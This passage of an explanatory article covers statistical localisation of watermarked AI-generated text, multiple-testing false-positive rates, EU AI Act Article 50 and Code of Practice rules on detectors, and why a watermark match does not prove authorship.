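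The proof assumes that unmarked tokens have independent scores with a known distribution, unaffected by the scores of the marked ones. He and colleagues score each four-token context only once to reduce the effect of repetition, and leave the remaining dependence from repeats and editing to future work. The minimums can be far below the true numbers. In a 5,454-token document where 2,008 scored tokens still carried the mark, the method guaranteed at least 869, and for the best 128-token window only about two. Combining passages can raise the minimum a lot. Three excerpts had separate minimums of 41, 23 and 209, but a joint minimum of 674.

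Wang and colleagues' method, BELL, avoids scoring every token, which matters for detectors that need heavy computation. It divides a document into blocks, samples a few tokens from each, and then concentrates on the blocks with the strongest evidence and their neighbours. It multiplies the e-values of the sampled tokens in each block, then applies a version of e-BH that weights blocks by length. This limits the expected share of reported text that lies in falsely reported blocks, however the blocks depend on each other. With a 5% target for that share, a 100-token block in a 4,096-token document needs an e-value of about 820 if reported alone, while five such blocks reported together need about 164 each.

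In tests on one model's text, BELL scored 21% to 23% of the tokens to find 90% of the marked text, while three older methods needed 80% to 89%. Its false discovery rate did not exceed 2.1% in any experiment. The older methods, which do not guarantee a limit on that rate, also stayed below 5%, so these documents were not a hard test of BELL's guarantee. The experiments counted a block as marked only if more than 60% of its tokens were. Wang and colleagues warn that simple token-by-token e-values are not valid for that claim, because a block can contain many marked tokens and still fall short of 60%. The guarantee then requires more elaborate e-values for whole blocks, and they outline several.

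*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) locates watermarked text at the level of single tokens. Its method, SPOT, tries a range of thresholds, estimates the share of false discoveries at each, and reports the largest set of tokens for which the estimate is acceptable. Wei and colleagues describe its error control as asymptotic, meaning it applies in the limit of long texts.

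False reports can still accumulate when a screener runs any of these methods separately on thousands of documents. In a document with no mark, every reported passage is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of reporting anything. If the university ran FissionGuard on each essay with a 10% target, it could get false reports in up to 950 of its 9,500 unmarked essays. It can avoid this by treating all the essays as one stream, because FissionGuard can start afresh at the end of each text while keeping its record of earlier tests. The 10% target then applies to all the reported passages together. If the university used the method of He and colleagues, it would have to divide the 5% error rate by the number of essays to have a 95% chance that every minimum in every essay is correct.

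## What European rules require and what a detection report should state

Testers depend on AI providers for their detectors. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text and make it detectable, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

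*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) provides the practical detail. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. As of 18 November, the Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission (2026) also published guidelines in July on how it interprets Article 50.

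Neither the Code nor the guidelines' chapter on marking and detection discusses multiple testing, but several of their rules affect how many tests a text will undergo.

### Rules that change the number of tests

Old keys are likely to accumulate. Under the Code, a provider may retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises previously marked content. A provider that changes its key every year would therefore hold six keys after five years. If each key has a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that tests all six would falsely match up to 6% of unmarked texts.

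The provider could bring the overall false-positive rate back to 1% by testing each key at a rate of one in 600. But for the watermark in the running example, which raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, this stricter threshold would cut detection of 400-token passages from about 95% to 86%. That drop is hard to reconcile with a duty to detect at least as well as before. The provider could avoid the problem by never changing its key, at the risk that someone steals it, or by asking when the text was written and trying only the keys in use at that time.

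If a provider closes down without a replacement, it must give its detector to the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act and will then have another set of keys to try.

The rules discourage giving every user a key, which creates the largest families of tests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator to fulfil it.

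There will also be far fewer keys than signatories. Organisations such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council have signed the section for providers, but few of them are likely to run their own text watermark. The Code lets a company that builds on someone else's model rely on that model's watermark and detector, so someone who queries both companies may run the same test twice. If so, the second query does not increase the chance of a false match, and a second positive result does not corroborate the first.

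For text inside a PDF, Word document or web page, providers must add digitally signed metadata as well as a watermark. Checking the metadata barely affects the false-positive rate, because a valid signature is practically impossible to produce by accident. Plain text can't carry metadata, so detection depends on the watermark alone.

The access rules make it easy to run extra tests and hard to count them. Providers must normally open their detectors to the public if the public may see the content. They may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, but only until more reliable methods become available. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups, and they get free access with unlimited requests. To protect privacy, providers must delete each text immediately after testing it. They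 may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time, but nobody can tell from these whether a matching text was the tester's first version or fiftieth.

### Connecting the detectors by February 2027

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues offer several ways to do this:

- a standard access method, which routes each query to the relevant detectors and lets other software interpret the answers
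- a signpost, which is a publicly readable mark in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a consortium that any signatory can join
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

The choice greatly affects the rate of false matches. Suppose 20 providers each have one key with a 1% false-positive rate, the tests are independent, and the signpost-reading software falsely detects a signpost in 5% of unmarked texts. The table compares some possible arrangements under these assumptions.

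| Arrangement | Detectors run on an unmarked text | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---:|
| Send every query to all 20 | 20 | 18.2% |
| Read the signpost, and stop if there is none | One for 5% of texts, otherwise none | 0.05% |
| Read the signpost, and try all 20 if there is none | One or 20 | 17.3% |
| 12 providers use signposts, and the other eight are always tried | Eight or nine | 7.8% |
| Shared detector, with the threshold divided by 20 | 20 | 1.0% |
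| Shared detector, with one key for all providers | One | 1.0% |

A signpost reduces false matches because an unmarked text has to pass two tests. The software must find a signpost that isn't there (a 5% chance), and the detector it indicates must then match by accident (1%). If the two errors are independent, the false-match rate is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. If the signpost reader and the detectors tend to fail on the same kind of text, the rate will be higher, but it can't exceed 5%, because every false match requires a false signpost.

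This protection disappears if the tester treats a signpost as proof of AI origin without running the detector, since the false-positive rate is then 5%. It also mostly disappears if the tester tries every detector whenever the signpost is missing. But a tester who stops when the signpost is missing may overlook a watermarked text, because editing may destroy the signpost and leave the main watermark detectable. Each provider can also choose its own option, so a missing signpost may not rule out providers that don't use one.

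Signatories that choose the access method must avoid unnecessary traffic to other services when they can read a signpost instead, so they can route queries without sending every text to every detector. The rule is meant to save traffic, but it would also prevent some false matches.

Multiple testing is easiest to correct for with a shared detector, because its operator sees all the results. But the correction greatly reduces detection in short texts. In the running example, dividing a 1% threshold by 20 cuts detection of 200-token passages from about 69% to 31%.

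No large provider appears to have announced which option it will use for text. The closest to an announcement is Massin's (2026) statement in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has been working with companies including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI on interoperable watermarking with SynthID. That leaves the choice for text open, because OpenAI marks text with textGrain instead. According to Rijo, OpenAI also plans to open-source its text watermarking technology, so other companies may adopt it. But a common method does not reduce the number of tests unless the companies also share a key or use signposts.

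The European Commission's guidelines allow separate detectors temporarily, until there are standards and a secure detector that works across providers and, preferably, can run on the user's own device.

### A reliability rule without a number

The Code requires signatories to demonstrate low error rates on varied samples. These must include their own marked content and other content, possibly from other AI systems. As far as possible, the samples should not have been used to develop the system. Signatories must report how accuracy varies with the length and subject of the content. They must test under realistic conditions, both before launch and regularly afterwards.

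This test is sensible in one important respect, because a provider that measures its detector with the key it uses can discover that the key is bad.

But the samples may miss some of the texts that people submit. The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from Article 50(2), so a provider could reasonably leave it out of its reliability tests. A detector may still accept code, and SynthID-Text's Bayesian score did badly on code when it was calibrated on web pages.

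Signatories also assess reliability across all their marking techniques together. For a PDF, near-perfect metadata could therefore make up for a weaker text watermark. The assessment covers only the signatory's own techniques, so nobody has to measure how reliable the results are when a tester combines several providers' detectors.

Neither the Code nor the guidelines set a numerical limit on false positives, whether for one detector or for several used together. All 20 providers in the example could persuade regulators that a 1% false-positive rate is low, while a tool that queries all of them falsely matches 18% of unmarked texts.

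Technical standards had not filled this gap by the summer of 2026. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote in June that interoperability standards still had to be developed for everything except signed metadata. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, the Code's signatories can use internal ones. The Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking, but it specifies no detection rate or false-positive rate at that length.

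### Should the rules set a limit?

The case for waiting is that the technology is immature. A study the European Commission (2026) published in May found that existing methods come close to meeting each legal requirement separately, but no method meets all of them. In particular, watermarks that survive heavy editing are vulnerable to spoofing, in which someone makes a text appear to come from the wrong source.

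A provider could meet a ceiling on false positives by making its threshold so strict that the detector found almost nothing, so the rule would also need a minimum power, probably for each length and type of text. A ceiling on the combined rate has the further problem that no provider controls how many other detectors a fact-checker consults. Massin objects more broadly that more regulatory complexity could be harmful while technical solutions are still evolving.

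Giving only experts access is supposed to limit the damage in the meantime. I am wary of that argument because the experts include police, journalists and universities, whose accusations can do the most harm.

The Code lists them by occupation and does not require them to show any knowledge of statistics. The people they accuse often won't be able to run the detector themselves. Published error rates would help outsiders judge an accusation, but Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, noted in August that Anthropic had released none for its detector.

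It therefore seems too early to set a ceiling for combined detectors, but not too early to require disclosure of p-values. Many detectors already calculate a p-value, and anyone who combines several detectors needs it to correct the result. The main objection is security, since an attacker could use a precise score to see whether each edit is weakening the watermark. That risk seems acceptable while only verified experts have access. The Code already allows signatories to add information to their results, so they could start disclosing p-values without a rule change.

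### A report that a third party can check

Signatories must let testers download a digitally signed result that contains at least a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the submitted text. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so readers can use it to check that their copy matches what the tester submitted. But the signed result need not include a p-value, a threshold or the number of keys, so the tester has to report these separately.

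Suppose a fact-checker tests a newspaper column with detectors from three providers, A, B and C, and each detector returns a p-value. (OpenAI's detector currently reports only whether it finds a watermark.) The completed report might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, fixed before testing | A system from provider A, B or C generated or processed some of this text |
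| Text | English opinion column, 900 words, about 1,200 tokens |
| Submissions | Complete text, once to each detector; no other versions or detectors tried |
| Keys | A: one current and three retired; B: one; C: one |
| p-values | A: 0.0002, after multiplying the lowest of four by four; B: 0.31; C: 0.74 |
| Correction | Bonferroni for three detectors; 1% target, so a threshold of 0.33% for each |
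| Result | A matches, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0006; B and C do not |
| Source of the p-values | A and C: formula; B: calibration on 50,000 web pages |
| Check on unmarked text | 30,000 English columns of similar length from 2021; A flagged 90, B 105 and C 240 |
| Family-wise error rate | 1% target; 1.4% measured, since at least one detector flagged 431 of the 30,000 columns |
| Attachments | Dated test plan, three signed results and a log of all queries |

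The columns in the check date from before any of the three providers marked text, so every match is a false positive. At a threshold of 0.33%, each detector should flag about 100 columns, give or take 10. Detector C flags far more, which raises the measured family-wise error rate to 1.4%, above the intended 1%. The fact-checker should therefore state both rates.

The match with A's key remains significant despite this problem. Suppose the smallest of the three p-values was 0.0002 or less for 41 of the 30,000 columns. Calibrating the smallest p-value then gives (1 + 41) / 30,001, or about 0.0014, which is higher than the Bonferroni figure but still well below 1%. If the match had been with C's key instead, the fact-checker would have had good reason to distrust it.

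This check takes 90,000 queries, which would be prohibitively expensive if providers charged for each one. Free and unlimited access makes it feasible for a recognised fact-checker, although the Code also encourages rate limits to defend against attacks. Organisations could share the work by publishing their results for common types of text.

Another organisation with access can resubmit the column and repeat the calculation, but it can't confirm that the fact-checker tried no other versions or detectors. A dated plan and a query log make selective reporting harder, though the reader still has to trust that the log is complete.

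With only yes/no answers at a 1% threshold, the report would have to state a family-wise error rate of up to 3%.

### Why a match does not prove authorship

Even if A's model chose some of the column's words, the columnist may still be the author. Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" about where content came from, because people also use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise. Someone may also have edited the marked text or combined it with other writing.

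Translation is the clearest case. When a model translates a columnist's Portuguese article into English, it chooses every English word even though all the ideas and arguments are the columnist's, so the translation can match as strongly as a column that the model wrote from a one-line prompt. The European Commission's guidelines list AI translation and grammar correction among the uses that providers do not have to mark, but a provider that marks all its model's output will mark these too. Stan criticises Claude's watermark for this reason, since it can flag text that the model only proofread. A commentary from CREATe, a copyright research centre, argues that such watermarks cover both too much and too little, even when nobody is trying to evade them.

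Suppose a university correctly matches 100 essays to watermark keys, and 30 of them are AI translations of students' own drafts. If it accuses all 100 students of having AI write their essays, at least 30 accusations are wrong. Correcting for multiple testing cannot prevent these errors, because the matches are correct.

A match does not show that a newspaper broke the labelling rules either. Under Article 50(4), publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

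A watermark could become part of the evidence about authorship in a legal dispute, but ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that how much weight a court should give it remains an open question. Drafts, a document's edit history and the writer's account can show who developed the argument and what the model was asked to do. The fact-checker's result supports only the narrower claim that A's system generated or processed some of the text.
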